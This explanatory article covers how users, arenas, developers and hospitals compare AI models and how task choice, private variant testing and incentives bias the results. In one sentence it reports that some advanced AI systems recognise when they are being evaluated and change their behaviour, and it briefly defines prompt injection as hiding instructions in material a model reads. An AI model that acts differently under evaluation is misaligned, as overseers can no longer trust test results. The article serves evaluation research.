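# Users as evaluators of AI models: who runs comparative trials and how task choice biases the results

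## What it means for users to compare AI models

An AI model is a trained program that takes in text, images or computer code and produces an answer, a document or a series of actions. The best known are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model's developer, the organisation that builds and trains it, tests it before release and usually publishes the scores. Users outside the developer often run their own comparisons. So do deploying organisations, meaning the hospitals, firms and public bodies that use a model they did not build. They give two models the same kind of work and judge which serves them better.

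Many users compare AI models informally. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers for *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) and found that 82% had tried out models on their own prompts or tasks, a practice called "vibe-testing". Most often they took tasks from their daily work and read the models' answers side by side. About 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what its published scores suggested. The volunteers were recruited through social media, and 94% were AI specialists or other technical people, so the figures describe enthusiasts rather than the public. Vibe-testing may be enough for one person to choose a tool, but a comparison that other people can rely on needs more structure.

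### What developers test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the kind of document developers publish alongside new models, shows how broad developer-run testing can be. It covers knowledge useful for chemical and biological weapons, exploiting software flaws, child safety, political bias, and resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. It also reports results on dozens of benchmarks in programming, mathematics, web search, office work, and medicine. Anthropic ran most of these evaluations itself, and outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute contributed others.

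A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school math word problems, and an answer counts as right if it exactly matches the stored one. Every model faces the same questions, and wrong answers don't harm any customers or patients. According to a table of testing methods in *HINT* (Chen, Schnabel and colleagues, 2022), tests on stored data provide a lot of data without affecting users, but little insight into how people experience the system or adapt to it.

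The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts tests into three levels. In model testing, evaluators run a pre-defined set of prompts. In red teaming, people attack an application to make it break its rules. In field testing, evaluators observe what happens when people use it in realistic settings. The Opus 5 card mostly reports model testing and red teaming, though Anthropic also monitored how the model behaved when used inside the company.

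### Why a good score may not carry over

Benchmark tasks seldom come from people's actual jobs. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences up to 2024 and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 17.1% drew any of their tasks at random from a defined range, while 27% relied at least partly on readily available data. The source of the tasks affects what a benchmark measures. For example, if a benchmark reuses an exam that forbids calculators, the examiners will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the score is little evidence of how well a model handles awkward numbers.

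Even a test on a perfectly drawn sample of questions measures something narrower than what a buyer wants to know. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the set) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider population of similar questions). Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a somewhat different score. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The scores are an even less direct measure of performance on a particular firm's work, because the questions weren't drawn from that work.

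A model may also have seen the questions during training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares this to a student receiving the exam paper beforehand. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some of the most advanced systems can also recognise that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour in response.

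A model's scores also depend on the wording of the prompt, the computing power available for each answer and the scaffold, which is the software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in steps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that these often differ between tests and the finished product. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. A workplace buys the model and its setup together. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on existing models. They found teams that had collected plenty of evidence of failure but still could not tell whether the fault lay in the prompt, the document search or the model.

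A NIST pilot gives a small example of how the level of testing can change an application's risk score. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes how the pilot combined model testing, red teaming and field testing on seven applications from five organisations. In the example scores that NIST published, 10 marks the highest risk of invalid or unreliable output. A meal planner scored 6.30 on scripted prompts and 2.80 in field testing, while an application for discussing television series without giving away the plot scored 2.29 on scripted prompts and 4.29 in field testing. The two applications did different jobs, so their scores shouldn't be compared with each other, and the meal planner's script had only eight prompts. But judging by the field results, a buyer who saw only the scripted results would have worried too much about the meal planner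 and too little about the television application.

Finally, people disagree about what a good answer is. Doshi-Velez and Glassman, in *Contextual Evaluation of AI*, give the example of summarising a patient's medical history. One doctor wants a summary to find chronic conditions, while another wants one to check whether a new treatment might do harm. A summary that serves the first may leave out what the second needs. They conclude that tests before deployment can give reasons to doubt a model but can't justify confidence in it. They think the proper test is the user's own judgement on the user's own task.

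Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 practitioners in research, industry and policy and found that a low benchmark score could stop a deployment, but a high one did not guarantee it. Product teams often built their own tests as well. Benchmarks are therefore a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, though it is harder to say how often the shortlist misleads. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 examples of good test results that did not translate into usefulness, including a hospital system for predicting sepsis that missed 67% of cases. Several of the examples, including that one, concern older or quite different systems, and a collection of failures cannot give the rate of failure. It does show that the gap between test results and usefulness occurs in several lines of work.

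### The steps of a trial

A comparative trial compares two or more models, or work done with and without AI, on comparable tasks. Whoever runs it has to recruit users, gather tasks, assign models to the tasks, get the outputs judged, combine the judgements and publish the result. Choices at each step can change the conclusion.

A hypothetical firm has 100 tasks in a typical month. Fifty are routine, such as standard replies to customers, and fifty are hard, such as untangling a disputed contract. The firm is considering two models, A and B, and asks its staff to compare them.

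An organization that compares AI models first decides which users take part. If it asks for volunteers, it will probably get people who already like using AI, and they may write better prompts than their colleagues or tolerate more problems.

The target task mix is the body of work to which the firm wants the result to apply, in this case the whole month's work, half routine and half hard. The task pool is the set of tasks that enter the trial. The firm could use all 100 tasks, draw some at random, or let each person bring whatever seems suitable. Only using all 100 guarantees that the pool and the mix are the same. A random draw gets close if the sample is large enough, whereas free choice leaves the proportion of hard tasks up to the staff. Task-selection bias is any difference between the result on the pool and the result on the full mix.

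The firm can give every task to both models, which allows a direct comparison but doubles the work. Or it can give each task to only one model, chosen by chance, such as a coin toss. This is called random assignment. Without it, staff might give the contracts to the model they think is stronger, and that model would look worse because its tasks were harder. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the pool, but it can't correct for tasks that were never included. The comparison also becomes less fair if people drop tasks after learning or sensing which model they got, which is called dropout after assignment.

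The firm would do well to make the comparison blind by hiding the models' names from the judge, so that reputation and brand loyalty have less influence. If two answers appear side by side, their order should also be random. Blinding is never quite complete, because a regular user may recognise a model's style.

The firm then combines the judgements. It might count how often each model won, average marks out of ten, or give hard tasks more weight because mistakes on them are more serious. Public voting sites, known as arenas, fit a rating to many thousands of votes. When the firm publishes its results, it should explain how it chose the tasks and how much the result might change with a different set. Benchmark developers often leave out the second part. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

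The argument for letting staff bring their own work is that the benchmark doesn't represent it well. Doshi-Velez and Glassman object even to user studies with assigned tasks, since a participant who does not care about a task cannot judge the output as its real owner would. That seems right about relevance, but when staff choose their own tasks, the pool may not represent the work as a whole, even if each task is realistic.

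An experiment by Itzhak and colleagues shows that changing only the framing of a task can reverse which of two models wins. They took 200 programming problems from two benchmarks, had a language model rewrite them to suit four imaginary users, and had other language models judge the answers from each user's point of view. When GPT-5.1 was compared with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B and judged for a beginner, one model's share of wins rose from 3% on the original prompts to 77% on the personalised ones. With rewrites that left out the personal element, it was 6%. Because both the users and the judges were simulated, the results don't predict what real beginners would choose.

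### Preferred, better or less prone to fail

The firm also has to decide whether it wants to know which model its staff prefer, which does the work better, or which fails less often or less badly. Staff can prefer a model that does worse work and has more frequent or more serious failures.

Preference is the easiest measure to collect, but it combines several judgements. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 92% of respondents said they judged answers by correctness, 59% by clarity and 41% by fit with their way of working, but people can judge correctness only as far as they are able to check it. In NIST's field tests, testers gave the television guide a worse risk score than trained annotators did (5.00 against 3.58) and the meal planner a better one (2.03 against 3.56). *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) compared models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with their standing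 on LMArena, where users vote between answers, and found that the rankings differed. Few people solve abstract puzzles at work, so this does not prove that voters favour models that are worse at work tasks, but it is a reason to keep votes and task results separate.

Finding out which model does the work better requires a standard outside the judge's taste, such as the time a task took, an expert's marking, or whether the code runs. Often this means following the work after the model answers. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, place "which responses did users prefer" and whether a tool creates rework for staff in separate layers of evidence. They point out that a correct output may still need so much checking that it saves no time.

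Failures need to be counted separately because averages hide them. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some error-prone models had benchmark scores similar to those of more reliable ones. Models can also fail in different ways on two tasks with the same average score. NIST found that a group of models scored roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. Results for each table question were fairly consistent across attempts, but the models were more likely to get the same argument question right once and wrong the next time. Users can learn to work around a consistent weakness much more easily than an intermittent one.

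The severity of errors matters too. One of the products in the interviews by van der Maden and colleagues transcribes conversations between doctors and patients, where a single error could reverse a diagnosis. A simple count of mistakes would rank a model that makes that error once above one that makes ten spelling mistakes, even though the second model is preferable. Chen and colleagues also observe that good average performance does not help if a person runs into a few failures early on and gives up.

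### Model against model, and AI against no AI

A trial that compares two models can help a firm choose between them, but it doesn't show whether either is worth using. Model A might beat model B on every task while both slow the staff down. To find out, the firm needs a trial in which staff do some tasks without AI. It can then measure uplift, the change in the speed or quality of a person's work caused by access to AI.

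Mondal and Bhardwaj define the usefulness of an AI system as a person's capability after using it minus their capability before. The difference can be negative, and it can be measured from either of two baselines. Comparing what people can do with AI to what they could do unaided at the same moment measures immediate help. Comparing it to what they could do before they ever used AI captures lasting change, including the loss of a skill through disuse.

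The two kinds of trial connect through simple arithmetic. Write Y_A for the average result with model A, Y_B for the average with model B, and Y_0 for the average without AI. Then

(Y_A − Y_0) − (Y_B − Y_0) = Y_A − Y_B

Subtracting one model's uplift from the other's gives the difference between the models only if the baseline, Y_0, is the same in both trials and therefore cancels. If one trial gave A to experienced staff and another gave B to novices, each trial has its own baseline, and the result mixes the difference between the people with the difference between the models.

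Some of the best evidence on how users behave in trials comes from comparisons of AI with no AI. The uplift measured in those trials doesn't show whether one model is better than another, but both kinds of trial can go wrong in the same way, because someone chooses the tasks and someone may abandon a task halfway. Users probably have a stronger reason to keep tedious tasks out of a trial if they may have to do them without AI than if they will get one model or the other.

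## Who runs the comparison and what they control

In the example of the firm with 100 tasks, one organisation chose the users, tasks and models, and decided what to publish. Larger comparisons often divide these choices. The public may supply the tasks, a company may choose which models they see, and a developer may decide whether to publish the score.

Five kinds of organisation commonly run comparisons on users' tasks. Developers test variants of their models on their own customers. Public arenas collect votes from anyone who visits. Companies whose products offer models from several developers, such as some programming tools, can compare those models on their customers' work. Organisations that deploy models run trials among their staff, and independent research groups recruit participants for studies. The table gives the usual arrangement for each, though individual trials differ.

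| Organiser | Who recruits | Who chooses the tasks | Who assigns the models | Who sees the data | Who can withhold the result | What the organiser stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer testing on its customers | The developer, among existing customers | Customers, through ordinary use | The developer, usually by chance | The developer | The developer | A product that customers use more |
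| Public arena | The arena, among volunteers | Visitors | The arena, by chance but at rates it sets | The arena; developers and the public see part | The arena, and the developer if the model is unreleased | Influence, data and, if it is a business, fees |
| Maker of a product with several models | The product maker, among its customers | Customers | The product maker or the customer | The product maker, and sometimes the developers | The product maker | Sales, lower costs, attention for its own model |
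| Deploying organisation | Managers, among staff | Managers or staff | Managers, or staff themselves | The organisation, and sometimes its supplier | The organisation | A good purchase, or support for one already made |
| Independent research group | Researchers, often for pay | Researchers or participants | Researchers, usually by chance | Researchers, and readers if they publish it | Researchers, and sometimes a funder or partner | Publications, reputation and grants |

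Users often choose the tasks, but the organiser decides whether to publish the results. An organiser can therefore influence what the public believes by withholding unwelcome results, without falsifying anything.

The incentives also differ in less obvious ways. A product maker pays developers for the models it offers, so it earns more if customers are content with a cheap one. Windsurf, which makes a programming tool, even ranks its own model against other companies' models. A hospital or firm wants a tool that works, but the manager who signed the contract may also want the trial to justify the expense. Research groups such as METR, which runs trials with programmers, have no model to sell, but they need funding and often depend on model developers for access.

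### Tests that customers don't know about

To find out whether a new variant is better than the current one, a developer can send each a random share of its customers' requests. It then compares, for example, how often people repeat a question, press the thumbs-down button or return the next day. Software companies call this an A/B test. The tasks are real, and customers who don't know about the test can't pick tasks to suit it. But these signals mostly measure preference rather than quality of work. The test also covers only the developer's own variants, and outsiders learn the result only if the developer publishes it.

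Customers can agree only in general terms to a developer's unannounced tests of model variants. When they accept a service's conditions, they may agree to let the developer change the model and study how they use it. They can't give informed consent to a particular test, because they don't know that it is running, how the variant differs or what could go wrong. They also can't refuse the test and keep using the product unless the developer provides a setting for that.

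This hardly matters for a dinner recipe, but suppose a nurse uses the product to summarise notes, and the new variant omits allergies more often than the version the hospital checked. The patient hasn't agreed to this, and the nurse can't accept the risk on the patient's behalf. The hospital may not be able to trace the errors, since nobody told it the model had changed.

A developer could announce that it runs tests, let people opt out, and offer deploying organisations a version that stays fixed. Announcing each test as it happens would make consent more meaningful, but people who know they are judging a model may give it different tasks. If the people who opt out do more sensitive work than those who stay, the test also provides less evidence about sensitive work. Losing that evidence seems acceptable where a mistake could hurt someone who never used the product.

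### Private tests behind a public ranking

Visitors to a public arena know that they are comparing models. The best-known arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena and then Arena. Visitors write their own prompts and don't see the models' names until they have voted. Arena uses the votes to calculate a Bradley–Terry score for each model, and the difference between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other.

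Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that Arena let developers test unreleased variants under code names, see the scores privately and then publish only the model they chose. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 such variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Variants in Arena's separate ranking for models that read images brought Meta's total to 43. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

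Choosing the best of several scores produces a number that is too high even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose every variant has a true score of 1200, and luck in who votes and what they ask moves each measured score up or down by 10 points with equal probability. A developer that tests one variant will get 1200 on average. A developer that tests two and publishes the higher score will publish 1190 only if both variants are unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average published score is

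¾ × 1210 + ¼ × 1190 = 1205

With five variants the average is about 1209, although the model is no better than before.

If errors in the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is roughly what a 95% margin of 20 points either way implies, the higher score of two equally good variants will exceed their true score by about 6 points on average. The excess is about 15 points for ten variants and 20 for 27.

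Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, each plus or minus about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

Singh and colleagues' simulation produced bigger gains, but they report the size inconsistently. One passage gives about 100 points from ten variants and another gives about 50 points from twenty, which can't both be right. The simulated variants also differed in true quality, so part of the gain came from finding a better model. A developer that finds and releases a better variant hasn't inflated its score, but it has had more attempts than a rival with a single entry. "Better" here means better liked by Arena's voters on the prompts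 they happened to bring.

Private tests also give developers data, because a developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt users send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7%. Arena controlled how often each model appeared. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the highest daily figure for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%.

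These prompts can help a developer prepare for later votes, because users repeat themselves and one another. Of the prompts that Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with arena data making up none, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, with another AI model as the judge. As the share of arena data increased, the win rate against a Llama model of similar size rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%).

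Arena also decides when a model stops receiving votes. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost disappeared from its contests, though Arena's official list of retired models had only 47 entries. This happened to about 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. Removing models can distort the ranking if users' tasks change over time. Singh and colleagues simulated contests among four models, moving gradually from one kind of task to another. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When they withdrew one model halfway through, the final ranking was in a different order from the one produced when all four stayed.

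Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this and said they began investigating because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely. Their affiliation is a reason to read Arena's answer closely, though it doesn't make their counts wrong.

### Arena's reply and its later rules

Arena replied that the benefit of private testing was small and temporary. It estimated that a developer that ran 50 tests with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points. The bell-curve calculation above gives the same figure if the standard deviation is about 5 points instead of 10. Arena also objected that the large gains in the simulation depended on a spread between variants that the researchers had chosen. This objection seems right, and the true effect is probably much closer to 11 points than to 100.

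Arena also argued that new votes soon correct a lucky score. If a variant starts with 3,000 votes and a score 15 points too high, pooling those votes with 3,000 collected after release reduces the excess to about 7.5 points. With 27,000 new votes, it falls to 1.5. The error therefore matters most just after launch, when a new model is likely to attract the most attention.

Some of the disagreement concerned definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and counts open-weight models separately, and the two groups total 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also noted that ArenaHard involves no human votes, so a higher win rate there is not a higher Arena score. It attributed the difference between the identical copies to ordinary statistical noise, since their margins overlapped. That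 is true, but a developer can still gain from noise by picking the higher score.

Arena responded to concerns about fairness by saying that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in the early months of 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. It explained that it showed strong models more often to give visitors a better experience.

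The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found an earlier response from Arena disappointing because it didn't address the unpublished scores. He argued that if a company can test dozens of variants and reveal only the winner, it has an incentive to game the ranking, and the public loses evidence of how consistently the company makes good models. More votes can correct the winner's score, but the other variants' scores would still be unpublished.

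The Llama 4 release raised a related problem because the model Meta entered in Arena's ranking was not the one it released to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was customised to appeal to human judges. Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests for inspection and promised to add the public version to the ranking.

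Arena has since changed several rules. By September 2025, LMArena (2025) was marking scores that included pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes had come in. It also kept a public list of retired models. The April 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), covers models that visitors can try shortly before general release. Developers must confirm in writing that they will release the same model they tested, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if the released one differs. The 2026 policy also typically gives public models an equal chance of being shown, with exceptions for new and leading ones, whereas the 2025 policy favoured high-scoring models.

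Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit the number of variants, for instance to three at a time. A later version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes neither requirement. Developers can test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before the test ends. If a model is already public, Arena finishes the test and publishes the score.

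Arena's visitors can give only limited consent to how their prompts and votes are used. They know they are voting on unnamed models, and Arena discloses in its policy that it shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models after removing personal data. But visitors can't tell beforehand whether a particular prompt will go to such a model, or whether their vote will count towards a score that anyone outside the company will see.

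### How Arena makes money

Arena is now a business, and developers whose models it ranks are among its customers. In May 2025 it raised $100 million at a reported valuation of $600 million, according to Verdict's *Chatbot Arena secures $100m to enhance AI platform*. That September, it introduced AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives developers and other companies detailed results from its users' judgements. Users can still chat and vote for free.

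In January 2026, LMArena (2026) announced another $150 million in funding at a valuation of $1.7 billion and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it worked with. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $30 million in December. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, reported that the figure had passed $100 million. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026), he also said that customers pay for what they use, so the revenue doesn't recur automatically as a subscription would.

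On October 8, 2026, Arena announced that it had raised a further $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round, and the investment arms of Salesforce and Dell also took part, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which cites TechCrunch.

Arena's first conflict of interest is that it depends on companies that care where they rank. It could lose customers if it offended them, but also if nobody trusted the ranking. Its pricing creates a more specific conflict because, according to the investment research firm Sacra, Arena's revenue rises with the number of tests and votes its customers run. The strict limit on variants that Singh and colleagues proposed could cost it money.

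Arena also promotes its own products. In October 2026, it released a new version of Max, which passes each request to one of several models, and advertised Max's performance in Agent Arena, its ranking of models on multi-step tasks. Earlier that month, it described using five million of its users' votes to train image generators, one of which reached second place in Arena's live image ranking. The same company collected the votes, built or trained the systems, and ran the rankings that evaluated them, though both may be good products.

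Singh and colleagues do not show that money bought a higher score, and Arena launched its paid service months after their paper appeared. Arena has published its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can repeat some of the calculations, but they can't use these to check the private tests. Arena also faces little pressure from competitors. The Next Web reports that Yupp, the only other start-up of this kind, closed in March 2026.

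### compar:IA, an arena run by the French state

A public body can run an arena without charging the developers it ranks. France's Ministry of Culture and its interministerial digital directorate, DINUM, fund and run compar:IA, which opened in October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) write in *compar:IA* that the platform aims to teach the public about AI models, including their biases and energy use. It also aims to collect prompts and preferences in French, because developers train models mostly on English and keep much of their human preference data private.

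Visitors don't need an account, but they tick a box agreeing to the reuse of their data. They write a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and may continue the conversation before voting. The site then reveals the models' names and estimates how much energy the answers used. By February 7, 2026, it had received more than 300,000 visitors, 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. About 89% of the prompts were in French. The site included 104 models, 29 of them proprietary.

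compar:IA is much smaller than Arena, which reported more than 82 million votes by mid-2026, but it releases much more of what it collects. It publishes the conversations, votes and reactions to individual messages under an open licence, after excluding about 5% of conversations because they appear to contain personal data. Developers may not use the answers from proprietary models for training. Anyone can examine the votes behind the ranking, which the site has published since November 2025 and updates every week.

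Public funding means the site doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it doesn't remove every tie to industry. The site at first ran models on free computing credits from several companies, including Google and Microsoft, and later began paying for its own use. The state also has aims beyond ranking models well. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that their promotion of the site may encourage people to ask more questions about French language and culture than they would in daily life.

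They also acknowledge other limits. The site collects no information on age, occupation or education, so nobody can adjust the votes to match the French population. Its visitors are volunteers, and many were probably already interested in AI. Schools and universities use it heavily, and about 32% of prompts are about science, technology and education. PIX, a national platform for digital skills, expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students during 2026, which could skew the mix further. People may also write short prompts to test a model when they have no real task for it. The models may also differ slightly from those sold elsewhere, since some hosting companies may run compressed versions without disclosing it.

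Because the site may publish any prompt, people hesitate to submit confidential or work-related material. Termignon and colleagues report that few prompts concern law, healthcare or internal administration. They advise against treating the ranking as a measure of professional performance, and suggest separate arenas for particular professions, with selected participants, explicit consent and restricted access to the data.

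## Trials by organisations in their own workplaces

An organisation can test a model on work that its staff would never paste into a public arena, such as medical notes and legal drafts. It also has records of how past cases turned out, and it knows the consequences of its mistakes. For example, a clinic knows how often it prescribes drugs for which a wrong dose is dangerous, while a developer may know how often its model gets doses wrong.

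A hospital that wants to test a model for drafting discharge letters goes through the same steps as the firm with 100 tasks. It could time how long each letter takes and ask a senior doctor to count the errors. It also has to control which patient data the supplier and the researchers can see. It should decide in advance what result would justify buying the model, because almost any set of results contains something encouraging.

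A single hospital may not have enough letters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two error rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

letters. If the model cuts the share of letters with a serious error from 10% to 5%, about 430 letters per group are enough. If it cuts the share only to 9%, the hospital needs about 13,500. It needs more still if a few doctors write most of the letters, because one doctor's letters resemble each other. An organisation without a statistician can easily overlook this. The supplier may also replace the model halfway through the trial, and the average result then describes neither version.

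### Radiology tools and sepsis alerts

Hospitals were testing AI tools on their own cases before chatbots became common. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed 23 managers in the radiology department of a major US hospital for 11 months in 2019 (*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, 2021). The managers, most of whom also worked as radiologists, were evaluating five tools. One estimated the age of a child's bones from a hand X-ray, one outlined brain tumours, one sorted chest X-rays by urgency and two looked for breast cancer.

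The developers reported high accuracy, usually as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a disease than to one without it. A perfect tool has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The managers then ran pilots on the hospital's own images, and none of the five tools met their expectations. One manager called the brain tumour outlines "atrocious" because they included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

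The managers had to write their own answer key for each pilot, and they relied mostly on one or two of the hospital's radiologists. For bone age, they averaged the judgements of two senior radiologists. For brain tumours, they used one neuroradiologist's outlines. Only the key for the breast cancer tools also drew on laboratory findings or a follow-up after three months, where these existed. Radiologists often disagree on such cases, and hospitals use different atlases to judge bone age, so a low score could mean that the tool was wrong or that it had learned another hospital's standard. Marking a brain tumour in the scalp is an error by any standard, but the bone age result is harder to interpret. The pilots measured agreement with local practice, which is useful to a buyer but isn't the same as accuracy.

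The managers also used their local knowledge to change a test of the chest X-ray tool. They counted an enlarged heart as normal, which changed how many patients the tool moved to the front of the queue. The developer probably could not have made that choice for them. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that the tools had learned experts' final answers but not how experts reach them. The ultrasound tool, for example, judged a breast lesion from regions that a physician had marked on one image, while radiologists often compare several kinds of scan.

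A product's accuracy can vary widely between hospitals. Epic, whose patient-record software many US hospitals use, sells a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's first version used the same fixed formula everywhere, but *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

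Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version is trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. That looks like an improvement, though the two ranges come from different hospitals. The new version's performance still varied greatly between institutions and it produced many false alarms, and the paper advises every hospital to validate it locally.

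A tool with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms, because most patients don't have sepsis. For example, a tool might flag 80% of patients who will develop sepsis and 10% of those who won't. In a hospital where 40 of 1,000 patients develop it, the tool raises 32 correct alarms and 96 false ones, so a quarter are correct. In a hospital where 200 of 1,000 do, it raises 160 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so two-thirds are correct. The tool is equally good at telling patients apart in both hospitals, but nurses in the first have much more reason to ignore its alarms.

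These systems classify images or predict a single event, so their error rates can't be used to estimate those of a language model. With both kinds of system, organisations need to check the supplier's figures on local cases.

### Penda Health's trial in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested a language model during real patient visits. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians who had a tool called AI Consult with clinicians who didn't. The trial therefore measured the tool's effect and didn't compare two models. AI Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI funded the study, chose the physicians who rated the visits and took part in the analysis.

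AI Consult reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for advice the clinician can ignore, and a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The clinician makes every decision. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The new version runs automatically, so clinicians couldn't save it for cases where they expected it to help, which makes the trial unusually well protected against task selection by users.

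Penda randomly assigned clinicians within each of 15 clinics, with 57 in total getting the tool and 49 working without it. The rollout ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025, and the main analysis began on 1 March. The paper's headline figure is 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

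Korom and colleagues report that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, avoiding one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or about 7 per 100. These figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from roughly 57% to just under 50%. The same calculation for diagnostic errors gives a fall from about 35% to 29%.

The raters saw only the written record, so some of the 32% fall in history-taking errors may reflect better notes rather than better care. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes had a median length of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. If a clinician asked a question but didn't write down the answer, a rater could mark it as missing. The raters also agreed only moderately with each other, but since they didn't know who had the tool, this probably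 obscured the difference between the groups rather than creating it.

It is less clear whether patients recovered better. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference wasn't statistically significant. By the formula above, a trial would need about 24,000 answers per group to have a good chance of detecting a gap of that size, and Penda had fewer than 8,000.

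Patient satisfaction wasn't a reliable guide either. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were reacting to whether they got the medicines they felt they needed.

Visits also took longer with AI Consult, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. If the average visit lengthened by the same amount, Penda's roughly 1,000 daily visits would need about 57 extra hours of clinicians' time a day. Penda knows its wages and queues, so it can weigh the extra time against the errors avoided.

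If the trial had ended after the first month, Penda would have reached a different conclusion, because treatment errors had fallen by only 4.3% and the margin of error included no effect. Penda ran the tool silently for the comparison group, so it could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. Clinicians who saw the red warnings that month left almost as many problems uncorrected as those who didn't.

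Staff then watched clinicians at work and found that the tool often answered too late to be useful. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds, coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. The 13% reduction is therefore the combined effect of a model and a management campaign. Clinicians also had more practice by then, so the improvement was not due to the campaign alone.

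Another organisation could use Penda's design to compare two models by randomly assigning clinicians to one or the other, keeping the same screens and coaching, and having blinded physicians rate the visits. Penda built AI Consult so that it could swap in a different model. A benchmark may not show which model suits a clinic best. Penda, for example, judged that a quick answer mattered more than the extra ability of slower reasoning models.

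### Copilot in the British civil service

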